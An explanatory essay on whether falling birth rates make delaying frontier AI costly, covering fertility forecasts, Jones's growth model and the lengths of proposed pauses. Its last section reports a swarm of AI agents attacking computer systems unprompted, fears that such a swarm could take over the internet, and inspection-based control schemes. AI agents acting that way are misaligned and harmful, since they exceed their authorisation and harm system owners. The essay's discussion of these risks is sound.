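# How much would a delay to frontier AI cost in a world with a shrinking population?

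## Why is population decline used as an argument against delaying AI?

Birth rates have fallen so far that humanity is probably no longer having enough children to replace itself. According to *Terra Incognita* (Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026), this has never happened before, even during wars or pandemics. The world's population is still growing because the large generations born earlier are still having children, but several big countries are already shrinking, and forecasters expect the world's population to start shrinking later this century.

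In the same years, a handful of companies have been building AI systems that can do more and more of the work people do. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. Some politicians, researchers and campaigners want to hold this work back because they think stronger systems could do enormous harm. A pause would halt the development of more capable AI for a fixed time or until some condition is met, while a slowdown would reduce its pace.

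One argument against pausing or slowing AI is that a society with a shrinking population should not delay machines that could do the work of the people it is losing.

The investor Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made most of this argument in a January 2026 podcast interview with Lenny Rachitsky, *Marc Andreessen* (2026). He said we are going to have AI and robots "precisely when we actually need them". He noted that productivity in the United States has grown about half as fast in his lifetime as it did between 1940 and 1970, and about a third as fast as between 1870 and 1940. He also noted that birth rates in many countries, including the United States and China, are too low to sustain their populations. If AI did not exist, he said, these two trends would have everyone "in a panic right now", because a shrinking population without new technology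 means a shrinking economy.

Andreessen was talking about jobs here, arguing that workers will be scarce and therefore well paid. He had addressed delay earlier, in a 2023 manifesto, where he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" (Fortune, 2023). He also called the planet "dramatically underpopulated" in the same manifesto, according to a separate Fortune (2023) article.

Others have made the same case for needing AI. Alex Schultz, a senior executive at Meta, told a Financial Times conference in November 2026 that the world urgently needs more productivity because of population collapse, and asked who would look after the old (Stenlund 2026, *Meta-chef*). Schrager argues in *AI May Be the US Economy's Only Hope* that an aging America will have too few workers to pay off its debt unless productivity suddenly jumps.

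Fewer people have explicitly used population decline to argue against delaying AI than to argue that AI is needed. J.T. Young did so in *AI May Well Be the Answer to the Developed World's Productivity Question* (RealClearMarkets, 2026), where he opposed a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez that would pause AI development on safety grounds. Young compared such efforts to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed textile machines in the nineteenth century, and contrasted the unknown dangers of AI with the well-known danger of having too few workers. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, the economist Robin Hanson treats falling population as a deadline for inventing human-level AI and warns that deliberately slowing AI makes the deadline harder to meet.

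### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Birth rates stay low, so there will be fewer people, and fewer of working age in particular.
2. New ideas come from people, so fewer people will have fewer of them.
3. With fewer new ideas, and fewer workers for each retired person, living standards will rise more slowly or fall.
4. AI can do the work of the missing people, in research as well as in ordinary jobs.
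5. Therefore society should not delay AI.

Demographers measure birth rates with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. The world's rate was five in the middle of the twentieth century, according to Scientific American's *What Falling Global Birth Rates Really Mean for the Future*. Replacement fertility, the rate that keeps a population constant in the long run, is about 2.1 in rich countries and slightly higher worldwide. It is a little above two because some children die before they can have children of their own, as noted in the Clearer Thinking podcast's discussion of depopulation with the economist Dean Spears.

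A population whose fertility stays below replacement shrinks by a roughly constant percentage each year, so it takes a roughly fixed number of years, called the halving time, to fall by half. Assuming 30 years to a generation, Hanson gives a halving time of 60 years at a fertility rate of 1.48 and 30 years at a rate of 1.05.

The claim that fewer people would mean fewer new ideas is more open to dispute. A shortage of researchers and inventors could hurt economic progress, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025), which cites a 2022 paper by the economist Charles Jones. But the size of the effect is unclear. In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that the world produced railroads, electricity and the airplane between 1820 and 1920 with perhaps 10 to 20% of today's population. He thinks science slows down mainly because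 the easy discoveries are made first. He roughly estimates that after a century, research would run at 10% of its present speed with a constant population, and at 7% if the population fell by 30%.

If Alexander is right, there is less reason to blame population for slow progress, but there may be more reason to want AI, since research would be slowing down regardless of population. Someone who opposes delaying AI could accept his whole argument and make their case without citing population decline.

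If ideas come only from human researchers, the number of researchers limits the pace of discovery. AI that can do research would make the number of machines the limit instead, and that number can grow while the population falls. How completely this will work is uncertain, and the people who hope for it tend to acknowledge that. Young writes that AI may turn out to be only part of the solution. Schultz admitted that fewer than half the people on his own team use AI tools effectively. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick forecast a long decline but allow, without elaborating, that "all of this could change with AI."

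### The missing premise about time

Even if all of that is correct, the conclusion does not follow. The first four steps support the claim that a world that *never* got advanced AI would be in trouble, but hardly anyone who proposes a two-year pause is proposing that. Andreessen's remark about panic has the same limit, because it concerns a world without AI. A town whose reservoir will run dry in forty years needs a new one, but it can still spend two years checking the design of the dam.

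The argument that we must not delay AI because we need it depends on a further premise, either that the years of delay would matter a lot to the population problem or that the delay would never end.

Delay here means the number of years by which a policy postpones the arrival of a given AI capability, which can differ from the length of the policy. A two-year pause might cause a delay of less than two years if chips keep improving during the pause and developers then catch up. It might also cause a much longer delay. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the LessWrong writer wolajacy (2026) expects a pause to scare off investors and bring on an "AI winter", a long slump in funding.

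One reply to the argument from population decline is that the decline happens over decades, while many proposed pauses and slowdowns would last months or years. The decline would therefore add little to the cost of a temporary delay.

Young cites a Congressional Budget Office forecast that the number of Americans aged 25 to 64 for each person over 65 will fall from 2.8 in 2025 to 2.2 in 2055. That is a serious change, but spread evenly over thirty years it comes to 0.02 a year, so the ratio would fall by about 0.1 during a five-year delay.

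Halving times give a similar picture. A population with a halving time of *H* years loses a share of 1 − 2^(−*d*/*H*) over a delay of *d* years:

| Length of delay | Lost at a 60-year halving time | Lost at a 30-year halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| 5 years | 5.6% | 10.9% |
| 30 years | 29.3% | 50% |

The five-year row is not nothing, particularly in the right-hand column. But these figures assume that the population is already falling at full speed, and the world's is not falling at all yet. Schrager puts the global peak in 2055, and Stenlund's article has 2064 as a possible date. A five-year delay that began next year would be over two decades before either. (The peak is later than the one that matters most for research, admittedly, since Japan, China and much of Europe are shrinking now and they do a large part of the world's science.)

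Andreessen's own timeline is just as long. He spoke of workers becoming scarcer over the next "10, 20, 30 years" and of the planet depopulating over the next hundred. He also expects AI to spread slowly, because regulations, professional cartels and unions get in the way of change. If AI takes twenty years to spread through the economy, a five-year delay moves each stage back by five years but doesn't lengthen the process, so slow adoption doesn't by itself make an early start more urgent.

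This form of the reply is mostly an inference from the dates. The closest published statement of it is in a discussion on the forum LessWrong. *bistrofan's Shortform* asked why anyone who expects very powerful AI within a few years would also worry about birth rates. One commenter tried to make the best case for worrying, arguing that if every country had South Korea's birth rate, know-how would disappear along with the people who have it, and caring for the old would leave less time for research. The commenter thought this might begin around 2050, which makes it a "non-issue" for anyone who does not expect AI to take very long, and added that an AI pause lasting until then would have a similar problem.

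That last remark is important because the usual reason for not worrying about population is that AI will get here first. Alexander, for example, sees only a 5 to 10% chance that the world reaches 2100 without being transformed by AI or genetic engineering, and concludes that population in 2100 is not worth thinking about. The economist Scott Sumner is less confident about the technology, but his *Fertility and the AI event horizon* also describes a point beyond which AI makes it impossible to forecast fertility or much else. Someone who wants to stop AI for two years can still use this reasoning, but someone who wants to stop it for fifty years cannot.

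A pause would halt development of stronger AI systems, but companies could keep using the ones they have, and demographic pressure could ease a little as they learn to use them better. People disagree about how much progress would continue. The essay *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* compares a pause today to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would have delayed most other technologies too. One reader replied that if AI stopped improving at its 2027 level, economic growth would still rise comfortably above 5% a year, largely through robots. Another participant was very skeptical, and noted that many pause proposals work by limiting the supply of AI chips, which robot makers also need. People who discuss a "pause" may therefore have quite different amounts of lost automation in mind.

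The mismatch reply addresses only the argument from population decline, and doesn't show that a delay would do little harm overall. If AI would double the rate of economic growth, a five-year delay means five years without the extra growth, and this is about as true in a country with a constant population as in a shrinking one. Andreessen's claim that slowing AI would cause deaths doesn't depend on population decline either, since people would die waiting for a cure whatever the birth rate. These losses could be large, but they don't result from population decline, so anyone who cites the decline as a further reason for haste has to show what it adds.

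### Postponed and forfeited benefits

How bad a delay is also depends on whether it postpones or forfeits the benefit. A postponed benefit still arrives in full, while a forfeited one is lost for good, for someone or for everyone.

Suppose AI would have helped to develop a treatment for a fatal disease by 2030, and a delay moves it to 2035. For a woman of 45 with a gene that will make her ill at 60, the benefit is only postponed, because the treatment will exist by the time she needs it. A man who already has the disease would have lived if the treatment had arrived in 2030, but he dies in 2032, so the same five-year delay makes him forfeit the benefit.

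In many cases, a delay postpones some benefits and forfeits others. If the disease were painful but not fatal, a patient cured in 2035 instead of 2030 would still have the cure for the rest of her life, but she would lose five years of good health.

The benefits that AI might bring to an aging country divide in the same way. If robots could make up for a shortage of care workers but came five years late, old people would from then on receive the same care as they would have without the delay. Those who were old and frail during the five years would have gone without, and some of them would have died before the robots arrived. For the country as a whole, most of the benefit would be postponed, provided that the robots did come and that there were still enough people and industry to build them.

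## How fast will population fall, and how does that slow research?

How long the world will have enough people for industry and research depends on when population peaks and how fast it then falls. Forecasters' dates for the peak differ by almost thirty years.

### Two dates for the peak

The usual reference is the United Nations' medium projection (2024), in which the world population grows from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falls to 10.2 billion by 2100. Hardly any of the decline would therefore happen this century. The UN normally updates its figures every two years, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024), so a new edition was due in 2026, but in October the UN Population Division was still presenting the 2024 edition as its flagship report.

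In August 2026, the economists Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick projected that world population would peak much earlier, at about 9 billion around 2056 (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*).

The economists think humanity has probably dropped below replacement fertility, which they put at about 2.2 for the whole world. Recent birth counts from 37 countries were 1.65 million below the UN's projections, a shortfall of 9.3%. Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines all had fewer births than the UN had assumed, according to a news summary of the paper, *Humanity likely dips below replacement fertility for the first time*, and the economists suspect that some African countries overcount theirs. After correcting for this, they estimate that the world's total fertility rate in 2026 is at most 2.19, against the UN's 2.23.

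That margin is thin, and they admit that the error in the statistics may be larger. Fernandez-Villaverde told Derek Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that world fertility fell below replacement in 2023, not 2026. *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) lists three other current estimates of world fertility, which range from 2.2 to 2.29. So nobody really knows whether world fertility has fallen below replacement yet. But the date of the population peak depends much more on fertility over the next thirty years.

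The two forecasts rest on different assumptions about fertility. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick took fertility data since 1950 for 236 countries and territories and split each country's path into a part shared with the rest of the world and a trend of its own. The shared part peaked in 1978. The countries' own trends now drive the decline, and 219 of them point downward with no sign of leveling off. In the UN's medium projection, the decline in fertility slows, and fertility recovers slightly in countries where it is already very low.

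Fernandez-Villaverde told Thompson that his forecast matches the UN's *low* scenario, and that he and the UN are arguing about "the second decimal". The second claim is fair for today's fertility rates but understates the disagreement about the future. The low scenario assumes about half a child fewer per woman than the medium one for most of the century, and its population peaks at 8.95 billion in 2053.

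The UN's forecasting record favors the earlier date. The 2019 edition of its projections put world population at 10.9 billion in 2100 and still growing. The 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 edition projected a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084. Thompson notes that UN demographers expected 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, but there were 230,000.

Recoveries from very low fertility have also tended not to last. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) followed 55 populations that had reached very low fertility by 2006. In 40 of them, the rate later rose by at least 0.2 children per woman, but in 32 of those it has since fallen back below 1.5. Part of the rise came from changes in when women had children. While women are postponing births to later and later ages, the yearly rate falls below the number of children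 they will eventually have, and it recovers when those ages stop rising. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) avoids this problem by counting how many children each generation of women has over a lifetime, and finds that wherever this number has fallen low, it has not come back up.

None of this evidence is enough to support a population peak as early as 2056. *Neural Forecasting* predicts fertility below 1.5 children per woman in more countries over the next fifteen years than the UN does, but fertility below 1.3 in fewer countries than the Global Burden of Disease project, a rival group of forecasters, does. A peak in the 2050s would also require fertility to keep falling quickly in Africa, where it is still almost 4 and the data are poor. The peak seems more likely to come between 2056 and the UN's projected date than later.

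### Why population keeps growing after fertility falls

Demographers use the term momentum for the growth that continues after fertility drops below replacement. A simple example shows how long it can last.

A population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls below replacement level. Suppose a country has 60 million old people, 80 million middle-aged and 100 million young, 240 million in all, and from now on every 100 people have only 90 children, a fertility rate of about 1.9. After thirty years the old have died, everyone else has moved up one age group and there are 90 million young people, so the total is 80 + 100 + 90 = 270 million. It reaches 271 million after sixty years and falls to 244 million after ninety. With a fertility rate of 1.5, the same country's population would peak after thirty years instead of sixty.

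The world today is near the start of that sequence. The number of children has been falling since around 2012, Fernandez-Villaverde says, but their grandparents are mostly still alive. According to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024), the number of women aged 15 to 49 will rise from nearly 2 billion to about 2.2 billion in the late 2050s, and the world's youthful age structure alone will add about 1.4 billion people by 2054. That would bring the total to 9.6 billion, above Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick's peak. They can be right only if births fall far enough below replacement to cancel part of this momentum.

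By 2024 the population had already peaked in 63 countries and areas, including China, Japan, Germany and Russia. The UN expects their combined population to fall by 14% over thirty years, or about 0.5% a year.

### From fertility to halving time

Once the bulge of older generations has passed, the arithmetic is simple. Each generation is smaller than the last by the ratio of the fertility rate to the replacement rate. If a generation lasts *G* years, replacement fertility is *R* and actual fertility is *F*, the halving time is

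*H* = *G* · ln 2 / ln(*R*/*F*).

Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick end their paper with guesses about where fertility will settle in different parts of the world. With 30 years to a generation, a replacement rate of 2.1 and no migration, those guesses imply the following:

| Fertility rate | Where they expect it | Decline per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | Very religious societies | 0.5% | 135 years |
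| 1.5 | Northern Europe | 1.1% | 62 years |
| 1.2 | Latin America | 1.8% | 37 years |
| 1.0 | East Asia | 2.4% | 28 years |

The time it takes the population to halve is very sensitive to fertility in this range. A fall from 1.8 to 1.5 children per woman cuts it by more than half, and would take only a modest number of couples stopping at one child or having none.

*Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2023) tracks births and deaths by age in every country and finds that population halves every 40 years at a fertility rate of 1.2. The decline takes time to reach that rate. In the paper's scenario, the world follows an earlier UN projection until 2100, fertility then drifts to 1.2, and there are still a billion people in 2340. The paper presents this as arithmetic about what would follow from low fertility, not as a prediction.

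### Why a shrinking research workforce leads to a ceiling

The economist Charles Jones worked out what such a decline would do to technology in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). He used a semi-endogenous growth model, an economic model in which living standards rise through new ideas, ideas come from people, and each advance makes the next harder. Its core is one equation:

growth rate of *A* = *θ* · *N*^*λ* · *A*^(−*β*)

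Here *A* is the level of technology, *N* is the number of researchers and *θ* is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra researchers help. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. A lower value means that some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With *β* = 3, doubling the level of technology cuts the growth rate that the same researchers produce to an eighth.

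The equation has a convenient solution. Measure all the research done from now on in years of work at today's rate, and call the total *E*. If technology is growing at a rate *g*₀ today, then

(*A*/*A*₀)^*β* = 1 + *β* · *g*₀ · *E*.

If the number of researchers stays constant, *E* rises by one every year, so technology keeps improving forever, but more and more slowly. With *β* = 3 and growth of 1% a year today, growth would fall to 0.25% a year after a century, and technology would take 233 years to double from today's level.

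A shrinking workforce changes this completely. If *N* falls by a steady percentage *η* each year, every year contributes less to *E* than the year before, and the total never exceeds 1/(*λη*). When *λ* is 1 and *η* is 1%, that comes to 100. All the research that humanity will ever do, from now until the last researcher retires, equals a hundred years of work by today's researchers. Substituting this into the solution gives Jones's ceiling:

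*A*∞/*A*₀ = (1 + *β* · *g*₀/(*λη*))^(1/*β*)

With *β* = 3, *λ* = 1, and both *g*₀ and *η* at 1%, the ceiling is the cube root of 4 (about 1.59) times today's level. A population decline of 1% a year corresponds to a fertility rate of about 1.55, close to the current American rate of 1.57.

| Years from now | Technology if researchers stay constant | Technology if researchers shrink by 1% a year |
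|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.36 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 1.59 | 1.43 |
| 200 | 1.91 | 1.53 |
| Limit | None | 1.59 |

The gap between the two columns is the demographic drag, meaning the technology lost because the number of researchers shrinks instead of staying constant. After fifty years, technology is about 4% below the level it would otherwise have reached, and after two centuries it is about 20% below. The drag builds up slowly, which is why the same model gives such small numbers for a delay of a few years.

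Most of the slowdown in the first fifty years appears in both columns. Even with no loss of researchers, growth would drop from 1% to 0.4% a year over that time because ideas get harder to find. Jones's result is startling for the very long run, in which progress eventually stops instead of continuing forever, but the two curves would look fairly similar over the next few decades.

Technology would top out at 1.91 times today's level if population fell by half a percent a year, and at only 1.36 times if it fell by 2% a year. There would be a ceiling even if ideas didn't get harder to find. If *β* were zero and the other numbers stayed the same, technology would top out at about 2.7 times today's level, because a finite amount of research would still produce a finite amount of progress. Hanson uses similar reasoning to estimate how much innovation a shrinking world has left.

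Jones's formula starts the decline today, but the world's population hasn't peaked. If the number of researchers held steady until 2056 and then fell by 1% a year, the ceiling on technology would be 1.70 times today's level. If it held steady until 2084 instead, the ceiling would be 1.79 times today's level. So the dispute between the UN and its critics, whose estimates of peak population differ by 1.3 billion, changes the final level of technology by about 5%.

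At the ceiling, income per person stops rising but doesn't fall, while the population shrinks toward zero. Jones calls this outcome the "Empty Planet", after a 2019 book on population decline. Total output would shrink, which matters for a government with old debts and promised pensions to pay. Jones also assumes that knowledge is never lost. A small enough population might not be able to maintain every skill that modern industry depends on, and then income per person could fall too.

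### The evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

The value of 3 for *β* comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They defined research productivity as the growth rate that a given amount of research produces. They measured the amount of research by dividing spending on research and development by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the money could hire.

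For the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth had not risen. Research productivity had fallen by a factor of about 41, or 5% a year. At that pace it halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort in that time to keep growing at the same rate.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also finds that research became less productive in particular technologies. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s (Moore's law), but keeping up that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as it did at the start. Research on crop yields became about 5% less productive each year.

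*β* is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth in technology. It is about 3 for the whole economy but only about 0.2 for chips, because research productivity there fell by about 7% a year while chip density grew by 35% a year. Relative to the progress made, ideas for improving chips have become harder to find quite slowly. The economy-wide *β* averages over very different fields, and it could change if research moved toward fields like chips.

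The 1.59 figure is also uncertain because a history of rising research effort and steady growth is good evidence for the ratio of *β* to *λ* but weak evidence for either one separately. Output per researcher may have dropped because ideas became harder to find, or because a larger workforce duplicated more work. If duplication is serious enough that *λ* is 0.5, the same data imply a *β* of about 1.5, and the ceiling rises from 1.59 to 2.52 times today's technology. A shrinking workforce would then hurt less, because some of the missing researchers' work would have been redundant.

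### Where more researchers could still come from

So far *N* has moved in step with population, but only a small fraction of people do research, and that fraction can grow. A country with fewer people can still have more scientists if more of its young people go to university or it spends more of its income on research. Poor countries can also build universities and laboratories they don't yet have.

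Research has so far grown mostly for reasons other than population growth. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2022), Jones broke down the growth in American income per person since the 1950s, which was about 2% a year. A rising share of people in research contributed 0.7 percentage points and more schooling 0.5. Better use of talent, such as letting women into professions that had kept them out, added 0.3, and having more of the population in jobs added 0.2. Population growth accounted for the remaining 0.3.

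All of these sources except population growth have a natural limit. Nobody can spend a whole career in school, and the share of people in research can't go above 100%. In Jones's accounting, American growth falls toward 0.3% a year as the other sources reach their limits, even if the population keeps growing as before. Falling birth rates would remove that last 0.3 percentage points, but most of the slowdown would happen anyway.

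There may be a lot of room to raise the share of workers who do research, though. Suppose that 1% of workers do research and the workforce shrinks by 1% a year. To keep the number of researchers constant, their share would have to double every 69 years, and would reach 100% after about 460 years. It could never get that high, because some people have to grow food, but the first doubling or two are feasible, and two would cover more than a century.

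Technology would also level off at a higher point if the research workforce grew before it shrank. If the number of researchers rose by 2% a year until 2056 and then fell by 1% a year, technology would level off at about 1.97 times what it is today.

The best hope for this kind of growth is in countries that have so far done little research, but Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick found the steepest declines in fertility in low- and middle-income countries. In 2025 the fertility rate was 0.87 in Thailand, 1.01 in Colombia, 1.35 in Iran and about 1.5 in Brazil and Mexico. These countries have many people who could become researchers if they had the chance, but each new generation will be smaller than the last. Much of the remaining population growth will be in countries such as Niger, Angola and the Democratic Republic of Congo, where the UN expects populations to double by 2054. Whether that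 growth leads to more research depends on schools and universities, most of which don't exist yet.

### Why birth subsidies may come too late

The obvious remedy is to pay people to have more children. In the second half of his 2022 paper, Jones models parents who choose how many children to have. They weigh the cost of a child against the pleasure of having one, but ignore the chance that the child will discover something useful to others. They therefore have fewer children than would be best for society, and a government subsidy could help.

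But the subsidy restores growth in population and technology only if it starts early enough. If the government waits too long, even the best available policy leads to the Empty Planet. During the wait, knowledge accumulates and population falls, so one extra person's ideas add less and less relative to the existing stock. Eventually those ideas no longer justify the subsidy needed to raise fertility above replacement.

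It is also unclear whether subsidies raise fertility. Geruso and Spears find that they can change yearly fertility figures a lot without much changing how many children women have over their lives. Singapore has offered incentives for decades and committed close to S$7 billion to them for 2026, but its fertility rate was 0.87 in 2025, down from 1.24 ten years earlier.

Even a successful policy to raise fertility would take a generation to help research, since a child born in 2027 might finish a doctorate around 2055. A later recovery in fertility would also leave a much smaller population in the long run. Spears and colleagues calculate that world population would settle at about 8 billion if fertility began to return to replacement in 2125, but at somewhere between 2 and 4 billion if the return began in 2175.

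### Does progress really depend on headcount?

Economists disagree about whether fewer people must mean fewer ideas. The IMF article on falling fertility, by David Bloom, Michael Kuhn and Klaus Prettner, calls the implications for humanity "rather ambiguous". *The Past and Future of Knowledge-Based Growth* (2013), which Prettner wrote with Holger Strulik and Alexia Prskawetz, proposes an alternative to the standard model. In their model, parents who have fewer children spend more on educating each of them. The children are better at research, and this can more than make up for their smaller number. The paper concludes that rich countries with low fertility have much better medium-run growth prospects than the standard theory implies.

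The objection that more education can make up for a smaller population is a good one for the next few decades, when there is still plenty of education to add, but it is weaker over centuries. If the population halves every 60 years, it falls to 1/32 of its size in 300 years, and it is hard to imagine schooling that makes each person 32 times as good at research.

History doesn't settle the matter either. Alexander points out that a world with far fewer people invented railroads and electricity, but this is consistent with Jones's equation, because a few researchers can produce a lot of growth when *A* is low. Comparing countries doesn't help much, because ideas cross borders. Denmark can use drugs and software invented elsewhere, so its technology depends more on the number of researchers in the world than on the number in Denmark. For the same reason, Japan need not stagnate as its population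 shrinks if research grows elsewhere.

A more serious weakness is that the model takes a value of *β* from less than a century of American data and applies it for hundreds of years, during which fertility also has to stay low. Persistently low fertility is plausible, since Spears and colleagues cite an estimate of a 90% chance that world fertility is below replacement in 2300. But Fernandez-Villaverde himself points out that people who still want large families could become a bigger share of the population over time. If their children also want large families, the decline might end without any policy.

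Finally, *N* in the equation counts only human researchers, and Jones acknowledges that AI might produce enough new ideas for living standards to keep rising even as the population falls.

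## How long are the delays that people propose?

Proposed delays to AI range from a two-week wait to a ban with no end date, and so far AI companies have adopted only the shortest. Population decline takes decades to do most of its damage, whichever forecast is right.

### Two weeks to three months

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies, including his own, must slow down how fast they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

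He wanted "an extra year or two" before AI becomes dangerously capable, but was not asking anyone to stop training models. He thought developers could greatly reduce the risk if they spent that time on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend.

His follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposed a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. During the wait, the company could still sell the new model and continue its research with older ones. Each wait would end on a fixed date, but the next model would start another.

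Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on its own. It is also delaying pretraining (the long first stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *AI: Dario's "Pacing 2.0"* (Parekh, 2026).

Amodei does not propose a longer delay because he thinks a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes that authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, that its benefits are large, and that companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if it ever stopped believing that companies can do so safely.

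In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) called the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would come before the company lost the ability to stop its AI. A 14-day wait for each would add up to 84 days. He considered even that generous, partly because it assumes no progress during the waits.

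### Why a policy's length differs from the delay it causes

Progress would continue during the waits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Suppose a company's current model makes its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and a new one would make it 2.4 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company does as much research as it could have done in 50 days with the new model, so it loses 10 days. If the new model would have made research four times as fast, the company loses 30 days. The total delay depends on how much each model improves on the last and how many new models it takes to reach the capability in question.

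In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) modeled the proposal using a forecasting tool built by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task.) They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by about five weeks.

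The AI Futures Project has published its own estimates for two earlier milestones. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these medians, shown here beside Gould and Bostock's results:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
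| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

The two sets of numbers fit together well, but they come from the same model, so neither is independent evidence for the other.

Lifland's medians for the longer wait assume that the rule takes effect in January 2027, barely a month after Amodei published it, and that it covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls this generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so companies could keep using minor upgrades in their research, which would shorten the delay. Each median also comes from a wide range of possible outcomes.

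The start date matters a lot. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect full automation of AI research in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows it down. If they are right and Congress takes a year to pass the law, the rule could arrive too late to delay that milestone.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining has an even smaller effect. In Lifland's model, it delays dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic continues its research in the meantime, so the training run presumably starts later but with better methods.

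The waiting period would therefore be much shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. But his proposed law would also let the government block the training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, and nobody can say in advance how much time that would add.

### Six months to two years

The best-known pause proposal is an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published in March 2023. Its signers asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, but no leading lab did. Other AI research would have continued, and labs would have used the time to agree on safety rules with outside experts. The signers wanted governments to impose the pause if the labs didn't act quickly.

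Amodei says a delay "made little sense" in 2023 because that year's models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own. He compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn from the ways today's models misbehave, so he thinks extra time is worth more now.

A newer proposal is for one company to pause on its own and see whether others follow. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which the company stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps also its smaller experiments aimed at greater capability, and moves its staff to alignment and products. If its rivals don't pause too, it resumes training. Irving's pause has no fixed length, but a company losing ground to competitors is unlikely to wait for years.

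If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months, according to Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think that if China paused too, without enforcement elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years. These are rough guesses, but they suggest that any delay much longer than two years needs a global agreement.

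### About ten years

The AI Futures Project wants such an agreement. Lifland writes that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. He and his colleagues don't believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. America's lead over China is much shorter than the time needed, so they would try to slow both countries together.

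*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, describes a scenario called Plan A, which it presents as a recommendation, not a forecast. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Without the deal it would have come in 2030, according to the announcement by Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), so the delay is ten years. Because the end date is fixed, the delay would be twelve years if superintelligence would otherwise have come in 2028, which now looks more plausible.

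Plan A stops the race in which each company secretly uses its AI to build better AI as fast as it can. Companies keep training and selling models, but in data centers that both countries can inspect and under a capability limit that the two governments raise together. By the mid-2030s, the AIs are about as good as the greatest human experts. Development then pauses at that level while huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment. Superintelligence follows once people are confident they can trust it.

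Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's writers, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the change should happen over "maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo said the extra time would let society prepare and solve more of the problems that superintelligence brings.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains why it doesn't go slower. The deal might collapse, as arms-control treaties often do. The nuclear agreement with Iran, for example, barely lasted two years. China might also have hidden some of its chips from inspectors. The AI Futures Project puts the hidden share at up to 1.5% and calculates that building a dangerous AI with those chips would take more than a decade. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, until people could train dangerous AI on equipment too small for inspectors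 to find.

Alexander himself adds that AI might solve other problems that get worse while the world waits, and he lists "collapsing fertility" among them, along with nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Few other supporters of delay count population decline as a cost. The risk from AI falls as alignment research advances, but the other risks rise, so at some point further delay does more harm than good. Alexander guesses that this point is "decades and not centuries" away. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate such a point formally.

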